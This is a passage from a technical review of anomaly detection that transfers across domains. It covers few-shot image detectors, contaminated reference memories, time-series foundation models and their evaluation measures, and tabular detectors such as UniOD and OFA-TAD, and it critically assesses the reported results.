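After training on MVTec-AD, NAGL reached an AUROC of 82.1% on BraTS, a collection of brain MRI scans, when given two healthy scans and one scan with a tumour as references. ResAD reached 66.2% when given only the two healthy scans.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the defective image. In the table above, the detector that uses only a normal image is untrained, while NAGL is both trained on another factory collection and given a defective image. Wang and colleagues did not report a trained version without the defective image. They also drew the defective images from each type of anomaly in the test collections, so the results are weak evidence of how well NAGL would detect types of defect that nobody has yet encountered.

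### Do defects in different domains leave similar residuals?

In the example with nuts and wood, the two scratches had similar residuals because a scratch raised the same feature on both materials. In *Value-order Decomposition for Generalist Anomaly Detection*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether this happens in practice. They plotted the residuals of patches from bottles, carpets, hazelnuts and brain scans. The normal residuals from different sources largely overlapped, but the anomalous ones formed separate groups by object, defect type and domain.

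Wang and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that residuals of different anomalies follow a common distribution. The plots can't settle the disagreement, because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and may distort distances.

The difficulty arises in the example if a stain changes the wood's features from (1, 7, 3) to (2, 3, 3). The residual, (1, −4, 0), is as long as a scratch's but points in another direction. A detector trained on scratches to look for changes in the third number would miss the stain.

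Zhao and colleagues propose replacing each residual with its value component, which lists the numbers without their signs, from largest to smallest. They discard the order component, which records each number's original position. The residuals for the scratched nut, the scratched wood and the stained wood then all become (4, 1, 0), and those for the two intact patches become (1, 0, 0).

The method, VOD, then makes artificial defects by pasting random textures onto the normal references. It scores a new patch by how far the patch's sorted residual extends in the direction of the artificial defects' sorted residuals, and averages this with the distance from the closest normal patch. The encoder is a frozen DINOv2 plus one layer that Zhao and colleagues train on labelled factory defects.

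With two normal images, VOD's AUROC was 92.4% on VisA and 88.5% on BraTS. NAGL, which was also given a real defective image, reached 89.9% and 82.1%. Replacing the artificial defects with real ones changed VOD's AUROC by at most 0.3 points on any of six collections. Zhao and colleagues conclude that sorting aligns artificial and real anomalies.

A less favourable explanation is that the score mostly measures how large the residual is, because sorting turns every residual into a descending list of non-negative numbers, and these lists all point in broadly similar directions. Almost any defect would then serve as an example. Sorting also removes which features changed, so a harmless difference of the same size as a defect, such as a darker grain in the wood, would look just like a defect. Sorting would not help a detector find an unusual expression in a photograph of a face either, because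 identity and head angle would still cause the larger differences.

The trained layer could in principle reduce the features that vary harmlessly, but it learns which ones these are from factory images. Zhao and colleagues tested VOD with and without this layer, using four normal images from each test collection:

| Test collection | Without the trained layer | With the trained layer |
|---|---|---|
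| VisA | 87.5% | 93.3% |
| BTAD (industrial products) | 89.5% | 95.1% |
| MVTec 3D (industrial products) | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| BraTS (brain scans) | 97.2% | 90.5% |

Training on factory defects improved results on other factory collections but worsened them on brain scans, an effect called negative transfer. Zhao and colleagues attribute the worse results to a bias towards industrial images. The version without the trained layer also did much better on BraTS than any other detector in their comparison.

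BraTS is only one medical collection, with 154 healthy scans and 1,097 with tumours, but the result suggests that the pretrained features and the general procedure of comparing with references transfer most reliably. The learned judgement about which differences matter transfers to similar products but may not transfer further, so the procedure transfers more widely than a representation of abnormality.

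### Using the test batch as the reference

Like MuSc, some detectors use the other test items as references. The simplest version uses batch normalization, a standard step in neural networks that subtracts the batch's mean from each feature and divides by its standard deviation. The anomaly score is the squared distance from zero afterwards:

s(xᵢ) = ‖(xᵢ − μ)/σ‖²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the batch.

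Suppose a detector scores each part in a batch by squaring its distance from the batch mean, measured in standard deviations. If nine of ten parts weigh 10 g and one weighs 20 g, the mean is 11 g and the standard deviation is 3 g, so each normal part scores 0.11 and the heavy one scores 9. If four of the ten weigh 20 g, the normal parts score 0.67 and the heavy ones score 1.5. If six do, the scores reverse, and the detector flags the normal parts.

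Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, built this comparison into whole networks. They trained a network on many datasets, drawing most of each batch from one dataset and about a fifth from the others, which served as anomalies. A picture of a cat is normal in a batch of mostly cats and anomalous in a batch of mostly dogs, so the network can't learn a fixed list of abnormal things and has to compare each example with the rest of its batch.

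The ACR method did well on images unlike those on the web. It was trained on scans of some organs and tested on others. When 1% of the test items were anomalous, its AUROC was 81.1%, compared with 52.6% for a detector based on CLIP. When 10% were anomalous, its AUROC was 78.3%. On MVTec-AD, where it was tested on each product after training on the other 14, ACR was better than WinCLIP at locating defects (a pixel AUROC of 92.5% against 85.1%) but worse at recognising defective images (85.8% against 91.8%).

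Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse ACR's average loss can be on a new dataset than on the training datasets. The difference is at most

C · TV(P*, P̄),

where C is the largest possible loss, P* is the distribution of the new dataset's features after batch normalization, and P̄ is the average of the corresponding distributions for the training datasets. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

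The bound is only useful if TV is small, and Li and colleagues don't prove that it is. They argue that batch normalization gives both distributions a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which should make them similar if these two quantities describe them well. But a coin toss that gives +1 or −1 has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian variable, and the TV between them is 1, so the bound is no lower than the maximum possible loss.

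Li and colleagues state that the method also requires training datasets related to the new one, items that arrive in batches, and batches in which most items are normal. If a worn tool spoils every part in a batch, the last condition fails and the method treats the spoiled parts as normal. A batch that mixes several products is also a problem, because a rare but sound product may look like an anomaly. To locate defects, ACR compares patches at the same position in each image, which works best when the products are lined up in the same way.

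### Defects among the references

References stored in advance can also contain anomalies, and a single stored defect is enough to make similar defects look normal. *When More References Hurt* (Kalantary and Khoramdel, 2026) measured the effect on photographs of steel strips, using DINOv2 features and a nearest-neighbour score. The memory held 51,200 patches from eight clean images. Replacing 256 of these (0.5%) with defect patches reduced the patch-level AUPR from 10.3% to 7.6%. At 20% contamination, it was 5.9%.

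Contamination from ordinary unchecked images did less harm. Kalantary and Khoramdel combined two clean images with eight unchecked ones and got an AUPR of 9.5%. In the unchecked images, 9.5% of patches touched a defect, but many of these patches were probably mostly sound steel, and eight images can include only a limited range of defects.

They then used the two clean images to filter the rest, discarding the 20% of unchecked patches that were farthest from any clean patch. This removed 78% of the contaminated patches, but only 37% of the discarded patches were contaminated. On images not used to develop the filter, it raised AUPR from 9.2% to 10.6%, but eight clean images gave 14.1%. Filtering is therefore a fallback for factories that can't check more images. These tests were incomplete, with five or six runs per method.

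Some ways of compressing the memory may make contamination worse. PatchCore's selection favours rare patterns, which include defects. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes how memories built for broad coverage can contain too many contaminated patches. Its remedy, CleanCon, needs no clean images. It keeps only the training images whose features are well explained by the other training images.

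But strict cleaning, which discards every defective image, loses some information about what is normal. *What Remains Normal?* (2026) finds that the defect-free areas near a defect contain useful normal patches that clean images lack.

### Right parts in the wrong arrangement

Clean references still don't help a patch-by-patch detector find swapped wires in a cable. Researchers call such cases logical anomalies, as opposed to structural ones such as scratches and dents. MVTec LOCO, a collection with both kinds, includes bags that should each hold two washers, two nuts, one long screw and one short screw. In a bag with three nuts, each nut has a close match in the references, because all three can match the same stored nut. A missing nut leaves a patch of empty bag, which also has a match.

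On MVTec LOCO, VOD's image AUROC was 66.7% with two normal images and about 71% with eight. None of the nine other detectors in Zhao and colleagues' comparison exceeded 72%. The researchers leave logical anomalies to future work because detecting them requires a model of the whole image.

*Towards Training-free Anomaly Detection with Vision and Language Foundation Models* (2025) combines a few normal images with written rules about which parts belong together, and uses CLIP to check whether a new image breaks those rules. It also pairs objects in the new image one-to-one with objects in the normal images, keeping the total difference as small as possible. An extra object, such as a third nut where normal images have two, is left without a match.

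Gu, Zhu and colleagues, in *AnomalyMoE*, do without written rules by dividing anomalies into three levels, each with its own group of small networks, or experts:

- Patch experts look for local damage. They receive patch features with added noise and learn to restore the originals.
- Component experts look for a wrong part. The method groups similar patches into components, averages the features within each one, and trains the experts to reproduce these averages after compressing them.
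- Global experts look for a wrong arrangement. They receive the whole image in compressed form and learn to reconstruct all of its patch features.

All the experts train only on normal images, so large reconstruction errors indicate an anomaly. A router chooses the three experts that seem most suitable for each image. Both component and global experts are necessary because the component experts average features, which discards quantities. Three identical nuts have the same average features as two, so the global experts have to detect the extra one.

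Gu and colleagues report better results than specialised detectors on eight datasets, which cover factory images, 3D scans, medical images, surveillance video and MVTec LOCO. This is evidence that one design can handle many kinds of anomaly, but not evidence of transfer to new domains, because the component experts need normal training images for every kind of object.

Combining detectors for different levels can also hurt performance. The detector in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) has separate branches for structural and logical anomalies. On MVTec-AD, which contains only structural anomalies, the structural branches alone reached an AUROC of 99.1%, but adding the logical branches lowered it to 78.4%. Users therefore have to decide in advance which kind of anomaly they expect.

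## Pretraining on many time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a patient's heartbeat, a server's load or the water level in a tank. Many series have several channels, one for each sensor. Detection by comparison suits time series well, because the earlier part of a series can serve as the normal reference for the latest part.

Foundation models for time series learn from large collections of series from many fields. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations of Time Series Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (Han and Lee, 2025) reports that one such model, MOMENT, was pretrained on more than 1.13 billion observations. MOMENT learns to fill in hidden parts of a series, a task called reconstruction. Others, such as Chronos and Google's TimesFM, learn to forecast the next values. Neither task involves anomalies, so engineers have to derive an anomaly score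 from a model trained to do something else.

### From forecast errors to alarms

The usual score is the model's error. At each moment t, the detector compares the forecast for every channel c with the value that the sensor then recorded, and adds up the differences:

e(t) = Σ |forecast of x_c(t) − x_c(t)|, summed over the channels c.

A detector that uses a forecasting model raises an alarm when the forecast error e(t) exceeds a threshold. One that uses a reconstruction model compares the series with the model's reconstruction. Both methods rely on the model predicting or reconstructing normal behaviour well and abnormal behaviour badly. This was a plausible assumption for older detectors, which were trained only on normal data from one machine, but a foundation model has learned from a much wider range of behaviour.

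Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, tested the assumption with TimesFM on SWaT, recordings from a water treatment plant. SWaT has 51 channels and covers seven days of normal operation followed by four days that include attacks. TimesFM received the last 100 values of each channel and forecast the next 32, without training on the plant's data.

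The error rose sharply when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but in between it fell almost to zero because the forecaster adapted to the abnormal values. For example, suppose a simpler forecaster predicts the average of the last 100 readings, and the pressure in a pipe jumps from 5 to 8 bar and stays there. The error is 3 bar at first, 1.5 bar after 50 readings and zero after 100, although the pressure is still abnormal. A better forecaster adapts to the new level sooner, so its error disappears faster.

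Uray and colleagues report an F1 score close to zero for this detector. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.) That figure is inconsistent with their statement that they chose the threshold to maximise F1 on the test data, because a threshold low enough to flag every moment should give about 0.22, the value they list for random scores. The pattern of errors still supports their conclusion, since a detector that reacts only to the edges of an anomaly misses most of it.

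They also tried the model's features in place of its errors. They joined the features from all of TimesFM's layers for all 51 channels and fitted an isolation forest to the normal days, which gave an F1 of 0.480. Measuring just the overall size of the sensor readings gave 0.782, and principal component analysis (PCA) gave 0.833. PCA finds the main directions in which the channels vary together on normal days and scores each item by its distance from them.

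Uray and colleagues attribute the gap to where each method gets its reference for normal behavior. PCA learns it from a whole week of data and keeps it fixed, while TimesFM takes it from the last 100 values. Once an anomaly has lasted for 100 values, TimesFM's entire reference is anomalous. This is an extreme case of the contamination that weakened the memory of steel patches. The explanation fits the results from forecast errors better than those from the isolation forest, which did have fixed normal data. The forest's input vectors were very long, so the 1/√d effect may have masked changes that affected only a few sensors.

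The study covers one model and one plant. It reasonably suggests that forecast errors could mark the start and end of a change in behaviour, but an operator would still have to work out which side of the change is abnormal.

### Anomalies that resemble the pretraining data

A forecasting model can miss even a short anomaly if it has learned to forecast similar patterns elsewhere. *Normality Constraint Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that broad pretraining makes this common. A steady pulse of 150 beats a minute is normal in a runner but alarming in a sleeping patient, and a model that has learned from many runners will forecast the patient's pulse accurately.

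Their theory assumes that anomalies lie close to the pretraining data. The consequence follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose the pretraining data contain a stretch x′ with continuation y′, which the model F forecasts with an error of at most ε. Suppose also that an anomalous stretch x and its continuation y differ from x′ and y′ by at most ρ each, and that a change in the input changes F's output by at most L times as much. Then

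‖F(x) − y‖ ≤ Lρ + ε + ρ.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on whether the pattern is normal in the new domain. As the pretraining data become more varied, ρ tends to shrink for anomalies as well as for normal behaviour.

To counter this, Zhou and colleagues add a small module to a frozen foundation model and train it on five normal samples from the target dataset. Normality Constraint Learning (NCL) works as follows:

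1. It computes the features of the normal samples and finds the few directions that account for most of their variation.
2. For a new stretch of data, it moves the features along those directions towards values typical of normal data.
3. It turns the adjusted features into a second forecast or reconstruction and blends this with the model's own output.

The blend stays close to normal data, but when the data are anomalous, the second output pulls the blend towards normal behaviour and the error grows. The score also includes a measure of how badly the adjusted features fit the normal pattern. The module has about 14,200 trainable parameters on average and trains in around two seconds.

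Zhou and colleagues added NCL to eight foundation models and tested them on ten datasets. They measured VUS-PR, a version of AUPR that gives partial credit for alarms near the edges of an anomaly and averages over several margin widths. The average VUS-PR across the eight models rose from 22.3% to 31.1%, and every model improved on every dataset.

SWaT alone accounts for more than two fifths of the average gain. Without NCL, seven of the eight models scored between 12% and 19% on SWaT, which is close to chance because about 12% of the moments in its test data are anomalous. With NCL, all eight scored between 53% and 65%. On the other nine datasets together, the average rose from 22.5% to 28.1%.

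NCL supports the diagnosis, because five normal samples are enough to recover much of what the error alone misses. However, it still needs data from the target domain, because the features transfer but the module learns what is normal from that domain's samples.

### Reading the features directly

Han and Lee's method, TimeRep, applies PatchCore to time series, with a memory of features from a middle layer of MOMENT. It uses neither a forecast nor a reconstruction.

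Han and Lee tested TimeRep on the UCR Anomaly Archive, which has 250 series with one anomaly each. A detector succeeds on a series if its highest score falls on the anomaly. TimeRep succeeded on 77.6% of the series, compared with 23.2% for MOMENT's reconstruction error and 32.8% for MOMENT after further training on the data. The best method without deep learning, DAMP, reached 63.2%. The features of a time-series foundation model can therefore support a strong detector, despite the poor result with TimesFM. However, they chose the layer and the position in the window by experiment, which may have improved TimeRep's result on this archive.

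TimeRep also adds new data to its memory during use so that it can follow gradual changes in a machine. It adds any item whose features are far enough from everything stored. Anomalies are also far from the stored features, so TimeRep would add them too, and a lasting fault would soon look normal. The archive is a poor test for this problem because each series has only one anomaly.

*ChronosAD* (Khan, Capogrosso and colleagues, 2026) has the most positive result. It feeds frozen Chronos features for each channel to a trained network that combines information over time and across channels. Its average AUROC on 11 datasets, including heartbeats, bearings and SWaT, was 97.15%. Without the Chronos features, the average fell to 78.83%.

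Uray and colleagues suggest that the conflict with their own result may come from a different foundation model, different datasets or a different detector. Labels are probably a more important difference, because ChronosAD trains on labelled anomalies from each dataset and the 11 methods it is compared with use no labels. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this and call the work preliminary. ChronosAD is therefore comparable to the linear probes on photographs of faces, which also had labels.

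The datasets are also unusual for anomaly detection. On TwoPatterns, for example, two unsupervised methods have an AUROC of about 50%, which is chance level, and an average precision of about 88%. Average precision at chance level equals the share of anomalies, so nearly nine in ten test items must be labeled anomalous. High scores on this dataset give little idea of how many false alarms a detector would raise where faults are rare.

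### Transfer between machines of the same type

Even nominally identical machines can differ enough to impair a detector. In *Cross-Machine Anomaly Detection Leveraging Pretrained Time-series Model*, Li, Sano and colleagues (2026) recorded three conveyor machines doing the same task. They trained on two and tested on the third, which had faults with different causes.

MOMENT turned each recording into 1,024 numerical features. A classifier using these features detected faults in the two training machines with an F1 of 0.94 and identified which machine had been recorded with an F1 of 0.99. The features thus distinguish the two machines at least as clearly as they distinguish faulty recordings from normal ones. Li and colleagues kept the 100 features that mattered most for detecting faults and fitted several detectors to normal recordings from the two training machines.

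On the third machine, nearly all the detectors did better with the selected features than with the full set. The isolation forest's F1 was between 0.6 and 0.7 over a range of thresholds. With raw signals, F1 stayed around 0.18, the score of a detector that flags every recording when 10% are faulty.

Using labelled faults from some machines to choose features can therefore help on another machine with other faults. This is a narrow form of transfer, to a single target machine, and it relied on 2,000 labelled faulty recordings. The argument that the selected features are independent of machine identity is also weaker than it looks. Only nine of them were among the 100 most useful for identifying the machine, but two random sets of 100 features out of 1,024 would share about ten.

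### Learning to spot a mismatch with the context

Another group of models learns to detect anomalies during pretraining. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Lan, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares a series of square waves containing a single spike with a series of spikes containing a single square wave. The spike is the anomaly in the first series and the normal pattern in the second. A fixed list of abnormal shapes can't be right for both, so the paper's model, TimeRCD, learns to detect anomalies by comparing each part of a series with the rest.

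This requires a large number of labelled anomalies, which Lan and colleagues generate artificially:

1. For each channel, they add up a random trend, a repeating waveform and noise.
2. They link the channels through a random network of causes, so that some channels follow others with a delay.
3. They disturb the result in one of more than 20 ways, for example by adding a spike, shifting the level or changing the rhythm. Some disturbances enter one channel before the linking step and spread to the channels that depend on it.
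4. They label the disturbed stretches, including those that the disturbance reached indirectly.

The full collection has 2.5 billion data points. A waveform that is normal in one series appears as an anomaly in another, so memorising shapes doesn't help the model. ACR used the same principle, treating cats as normal in some batches and anomalous in others.

During training, the model has one output that reconstructs hidden parts of the series and another that marks anomalies. It minimises

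λ · ‖M ⊙ (X̂ − X)‖² + BCE(σ(a), y).

In the first term, X is the series, X̂ is its reconstruction, M is a mask that selects the hidden 15%, and λ sets the term's weight. In the second term, σ(a) is the predicted probability of an anomaly at each time step and y is the label. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is large when the model is confidently wrong. At inference, the model processes up to 5,000 time steps at once, and only its anomaly output is used.

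An experiment on the UCR archive separates the effects of training and scoring. All five versions have the same architecture and use the same artificial data.

| Training | Score | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and anomaly labels together | anomaly output | 33.57% |
| Reconstruction and anomaly labels together | reconstruction error | 4.08% |
| Reconstruction only | reconstruction error | 3.35% |
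| Anomaly labels only | anomaly output | 5.90% |
| Reconstruction first, then anomaly output on frozen features | anomaly output | 26.11% |

Reconstruction error is a poor anomaly score, but training a model to reconstruct time series is valuable because the features it learns from reconstruction alone contain most of the information the anomaly output needs. The anomaly labels are too sparse to train a good model from scratch.

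Lan and colleagues compared TimeRCD with six other detectors on 16 datasets, without training any of them on the target data. With four measures per dataset, TimeRCD came first in 38 of the 64 comparisons and second in 14. The ranking excluded results for two rival models on datasets that might have been in their pretraining data.

One of the six was a moving variance rather than a foundation model. It scores each moment by the variance of the values in a short window around it, so it reacts to any burst of activity. TimeRCD had a higher VUS-PR than the moving variance on 13 of the 16 datasets, often by a large margin (27.5% against 6.9% on the UCR archive). But the moving variance did better than the forecast errors of TimesFM on nine of the 16 datasets, and better than those of Chronos on nine. Pretraining on forecasting alone thus gave no clear advantage over the moving variance.

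Detectors fitted to each dataset still did better where anomalies last a long time. On SWaT, TimeRCD's VUS-PR was 18.5%, compared with 47.4% for a detector trained on normal data from the plant. Lan and colleagues found a related weakness on Stock, a dataset with frequent outliers, where TimeRCD reached 72.7% and detection from TimesFM's forecast errors reached 98.4%. TimeRCD compares points with their context, which nobody has checked for anomalies, so if many points in the window are anomalous, they become part of what defines normal.

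### Choosing the view in which an anomaly stands out

*TimeRadar* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses another reason that anomalies can be hard to detect. When a machine starts to vibrate slightly faster, its curve looks much like the normal one, but its frequencies are clearly different. A short stretch with an odd shape stands out in the curve but hardly affects the overall frequencies. Some anomalies are therefore harder to detect than others for a model that uses only the curve or only the frequencies.

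The fractional Fourier transform provides a continuous range of views between the two. It rotates a series by an angle α, where α = 0 leaves the series as it is and α = 90° gives the ordinary Fourier transform, which describes the series by its frequencies. TimeRadar has a small network that computes the angle from the series itself:

α = r · 90°, with r between 0 and 1.

The model then hides parts of the rotated series, reconstructs them and converts the result back. A second component compares each part with its neighbours and learns to keep normal parts close to their context and anomalous parts at a distance. On eight benchmarks, the model outperformed competing methods by an average of 10.5% in AUROC and 29.4% in AUPR.

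TimeRadar adapts to a new domain by changing the angle from which it views the data. This resembles choosing the relevant attributes for each task, which the toy model with Gaussian attributes suggests a universal detector would need to do. However, TimeRadar chooses the angle largely by how well it can then reconstruct the series, and the angle that makes a series easiest to reconstruct may not make a particular fault most visible.

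### What artificial anomalies assume

Training on artificial anomalies can work only if real anomalies resemble them in the relevant ways. For TimeRCD, this requires at least that real normal data behave roughly like a trend, a repeating pattern and some noise, and that sensors influence one another in the simple, delayed way its generator uses. Irregular bursts of requests to a web server may not fit these assumptions.

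A second assumption is that an anomaly is a departure from the surrounding context. An office building's electricity use drops on a public holiday, which breaks its weekly pattern as a failed meter would. The generator labels every such break as an anomaly, so its labels don't train a model to distinguish the holiday from the failure. Conversely, a pump that was already faulty when the recording began may not break its context.

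Zhou and colleagues warn that poor artificial anomalies may teach a model to recognise artificial deviations that don't occur in real data. An experiment by Lan and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. They trained the same architecture on three collections of 350 million data points and averaged the results over the datasets with a single channel:

| Normal series | Artificial anomalies | F1-T | VUS-PR |
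|---|---|---|---|
| generated | their own | 56.9% | 47.8% |
| generated | method from an earlier model, DADA | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| real | method from DADA | 7.3% | 10.2% |

F1-T, a variant of F1, is one of the four measures Lan and colleagues use. The two methods of making anomalies led to similar results by VUS-PR, but training on real series gave far worse results than training on generated ones. Lan and colleagues take this as evidence for using generated data. One possible reason for the gap is that real series contain unlabelled anomalies, which count as normal in training. Another is that some of the test data are also artificial. TimeRCD's highest VUS-PR in the zero-shot comparison, 91.7%, was on TODS, where both the series and the anomalies are generated.

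The success on many real datasets still suggests that faults in very different systems share breaks in level, rhythm or shape. A model can learn to recognize these breaks once and then detect them in many domains, as it can with visible damage in photographs.

### Pretraining on the target or on other datasets

*SC-JEPA* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares pretraining on the target dataset with pretraining on other datasets. The model is given 100 time steps and has to predict whether the next 100 will contain an anomaly, which is harder than detection. It is pretrained without labels to predict the features of the next window instead of its exact values. It represents each piece of a window as a mixture of 128 learned patterns.

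The researchers pretrained SC-JEPA either on the target dataset's training data or on three other datasets. They repeated this for four targets and for two other models, TS2Vec and PatchTST. The table gives the AUROC for SC-JEPA, with the standard deviation over five runs, and the change in points for all three models.

| Target | Pretrained on target | Pretrained on other three | Change | Change, TS2Vec | Change, PatchTST |
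|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL (spacecraft) | 66.08 ± 3.25 | 67.13 ± 6.15 | +1.05 | −2.86 | +0.37 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 65.41 ± 2.06 | 68.88 ± 1.45 | +3.47 | −3.94 | −2.85 |
| SWaT (water plant) | 84.95 ± 0.82 | 82.96 ± 0.40 | −1.99 | −0.85 | −13.17 |
| PSM (servers) | 77.85 ± 1.28 | 66.80 ± 6.02 | −11.05 | −15.91 | −22.04 |

The gain on MSL is much smaller than the variation between runs, so it is best treated as no difference. The gain on SMAP is larger, but SMAP and MSL both contain NASA spacecraft data, and each was a source for the other. The loss on PSM is large for all three models. (The paper's main text gives relative changes, so it lists SC-JEPA's loss as 14.19%.) PSM comes from servers and the other three datasets don't, which may explain the loss. But SWaT had no similar source either, and SC-JEPA and TS2Vec lost only a point or two on it.

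The experiment tests whether features transfer, not whether a notion of abnormality does, because in both settings He and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled anomalies from the first 60% of the target's test data. They chose the threshold on the next 20% and tested on the rest. The comparison also lacks a model without pretraining, so the small loss on SWaT could mean that the features transfer well or that most of the performance comes from the classifier. Even with pretraining on the target, the AUROC on MSL is only 66%, which is weak for a warning system.

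### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Many older papers on time series used point adjustment, a rule that counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any moment in it. Suppose a series has 10,000 steps with one anomaly of 500 steps, and a detector flags 1% of all steps at random. It has a 99.3% chance of hitting the anomaly at least once, and if it does, its recall becomes 100%. It also raises about 95 false alarms, for a precision of 500/595, or 84%, and an F1 of 0.91. Without the adjustment, F1 is below 0.02.

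Point adjustment would also inflate TimesFM's score on SWaT, because forecast errors that spike only at the edges of an anomaly would count as detecting all of it. A forecaster can therefore look excellent or useless as a detector depending on whether this rule is applied.

In 2024 Liu and Paparrizos published TSB-AD, a benchmark intended to make comparisons of anomaly detectors more reliable. Zhou and colleagues cite it for the finding that point-adjusted measures can severely overestimate performance, and they use VUS-PR as their main measure. Under this stricter measure, foundation models look less impressive and simple methods look better. Lan and colleagues fitted one such method, Sub-PCA from the TSB-AD paper, to each of their 16 datasets. It had a higher VUS-PR than TimeRCD on six of them, including SWaT (43.0% against 18.5%).

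Even without point adjustment, different measures can give different rankings. On NEK, TimeRCD came first of seven by three of the four measures but fifth by Affiliation-F1, which depends on how close alarms are to the true anomalies. On MGAB it came first by all four, but its VUS-PR was only 3.1%, so most of its alarms would be false. This result counts the same as a 92% on TODS in the total of 38 first places.

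Earlier research found flaws in several popular benchmarks, including Yahoo, NAB, IOPS and the NASA data, which is why Han and Lee chose the UCR archive. Five of the 16 datasets Lan and colleagues used come from these benchmarks, as do two of the four in the SC-JEPA comparison.

Finally, the same model can get very different results on nominally the same test. Zhou and colleagues report that Chronos without adaptation has a VUS-PR of 59.8% on SWaT and 39.4% on MSL, while Lan and colleagues report 16.4% and 8.3%. Differences in window length, data preparation or channel handling could be responsible. These gaps are larger than most of the improvements either paper reports, so a ranking is only informative within a single study.

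## Pretraining across tables and graphs

Tables from different fields lack the shared format of photographs, in which a scratch on metal and a mole on skin can both appear as a dark patch. The third column may hold blood pressure in a hospital's table, account balances in a bank's and bytes sent in a log of network connections, so the number 140 means something different in each. Li and colleagues call this the "semantic gap" between tables, which usually also differ in their number of columns. No fixed pattern in the raw values can therefore indicate abnormality across tables. A detector for many tables first has to convert them to a common form, and the choice of form largely determines what can transfer.

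### Replacing columns with similarities

Fu and Fan (2025), in *UniOD*, a paper published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, discard the columns and keep only how similar the rows are to one another. Their detector, UniOD, converts a table in four steps:

1. For every pair of rows a and b, it computes a similarity A(a, b) = exp(−‖x_a − x_b‖² / 2σ²). This is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The scale σ is proportional to the average distance between rows in that table, so tables with large and small numbers give comparable similarities.
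2. It repeats this with five values of σ, from about half the average distance to a little over twice that distance. The smallest σ separates close neighbours from all other rows, and the largest separates fairly distant rows from very distant ones.
3. It compresses each of the five similarity matrices to 256 numbers per row with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of summarising a matrix by its main directions. Every row of every table now has 1,280 numbers.
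4. It treats the rows as nodes in a network, with the similarities as the strengths of the links. Graph neural networks, which update each node using information from its neighbours, and transformers then estimate the probability that each row is an outlier.

Fu and Fan trained UniOD's networks on 15 "historical" tables with labelled outliers, plus five random samples of each table. UniOD then runs on a new table without further training. It needs no clean reference data because it compares each row with the rest of the table, which may include unlabelled outliers.

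The paper also proves a guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new table exceeds the average loss on the M historical tables by at most

C(M) + 3β · √(ln(2/δ) / 2M),

where β is the largest possible loss and C(M) is a term that grows with the depth and weights of the networks. The proof treats the historical tables as random draws from the same population as the new one, which nobody can check for a table from an unfamiliar field. The bound is also too loose to explain the results. With M = 15 and δ = 5%, the second term alone is 1.05β, more than the largest possible loss, and reducing it to 0.1β would take about 1,660 tables. The theorem does fit one experimental finding, which is that performance improved as Fu and Fan increased the number of historical tables from one to 15.

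They tested UniOD on 30 tables from ADBench, a standard benchmark, split into two groups of 15. They trained on one group and tested on the other, then swapped the groups. They also used the historical tables to choose the settings of the 17 rival methods. The results table compares UniOD with two simple detectors and two other networks trained on the same historical tables.

| Detector | AUROC, group I | AUPR, group I | AUROC, group II |
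|---|---|---|---|
| UniOD | 78.9% | 45.4% | 78.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 44.3% | 78.5% |
| Isolation forest | 77.6% | 47.6% | 75.6% |
| Transformer on raw columns | 69.2% | 38.6% | 62.0% |
| Classifier on compressed columns | 66.1% | 34.7% | 67.2% |

UniOD had the highest average AUROC in both groups, but its lead over nearest neighbours was 2.9 points in group I and less than 0.1 in group II. The isolation forest had a higher AUPR than UniOD in group I. The two other trained networks did much worse than the simple detectors, so training on historical tables helped only when the tables had a suitable common form.

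The averages do not show how much the results varied between tables. On a table of handwritten digits, UniOD reached 73.8% and nearest neighbours only 39.9%, so UniOD had learned something beyond the distance between points. On a table of fetal heart measurements, UniOD reached 51.2%, compared with 78.5% for ECOD, a method that flags extreme values in individual columns. UniOD discards the individual columns in its first step, which may explain its low score.

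### Reading a list of distances

Li and colleagues' detector, OFA-TAD, represents each row even more simply, by its distances to the 80 closest normal rows in the same table. These distances tend to be short for normal rows and longer for anomalies such as a fraudulent payment or an abnormal patient record. OFA-TAD converts each distance to a percentile of the distances among normal rows, so that distances in a bank's table are comparable to those in a hospital's.

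Distances depend heavily on how the columns are scaled. If one column is in pounds and another in millions of pounds, the first dominates. OFA-TAD therefore computes the distances on the raw values and under three different scalings. A small network scores each list of distances, and another decides how much weight each score gets for each row. On a table of card fraud, most of the weight went to the score from columns rescaled to the same mean and spread. On a table of handwritten digits, most went to the score from columns rescaled to the same minimum and maximum.

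Li and colleagues trained OFA-TAD once, on normal rows from seven tables and on artificial anomalies. They made these anomalies by extrapolating beyond the normal data, mixing rows from different clusters, adding noise and hiding values. They tested it on 34 other tables, giving it normal rows from each. Its average AUROC was 83.5%, compared with 80.0% for nearest neighbours and 81.8% for the best of the nine baselines, all of which used a separate model for each table. These figures are not comparable with UniOD's, because UniOD was not given clean normal rows.

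Of the 34 tables, 23 come from fields that also supplied training tables, such as healthcare, and 11 come from other fields. OFA-TAD's average lead over nearest neighbours was 3.1 points on the first group and 4.1 points on the second. If the network had learned patterns specific to a field, such as what disease looks like, its lead should have been larger in the fields it trained on. Each additional training table raised AUROC by only 0.18 points on average.

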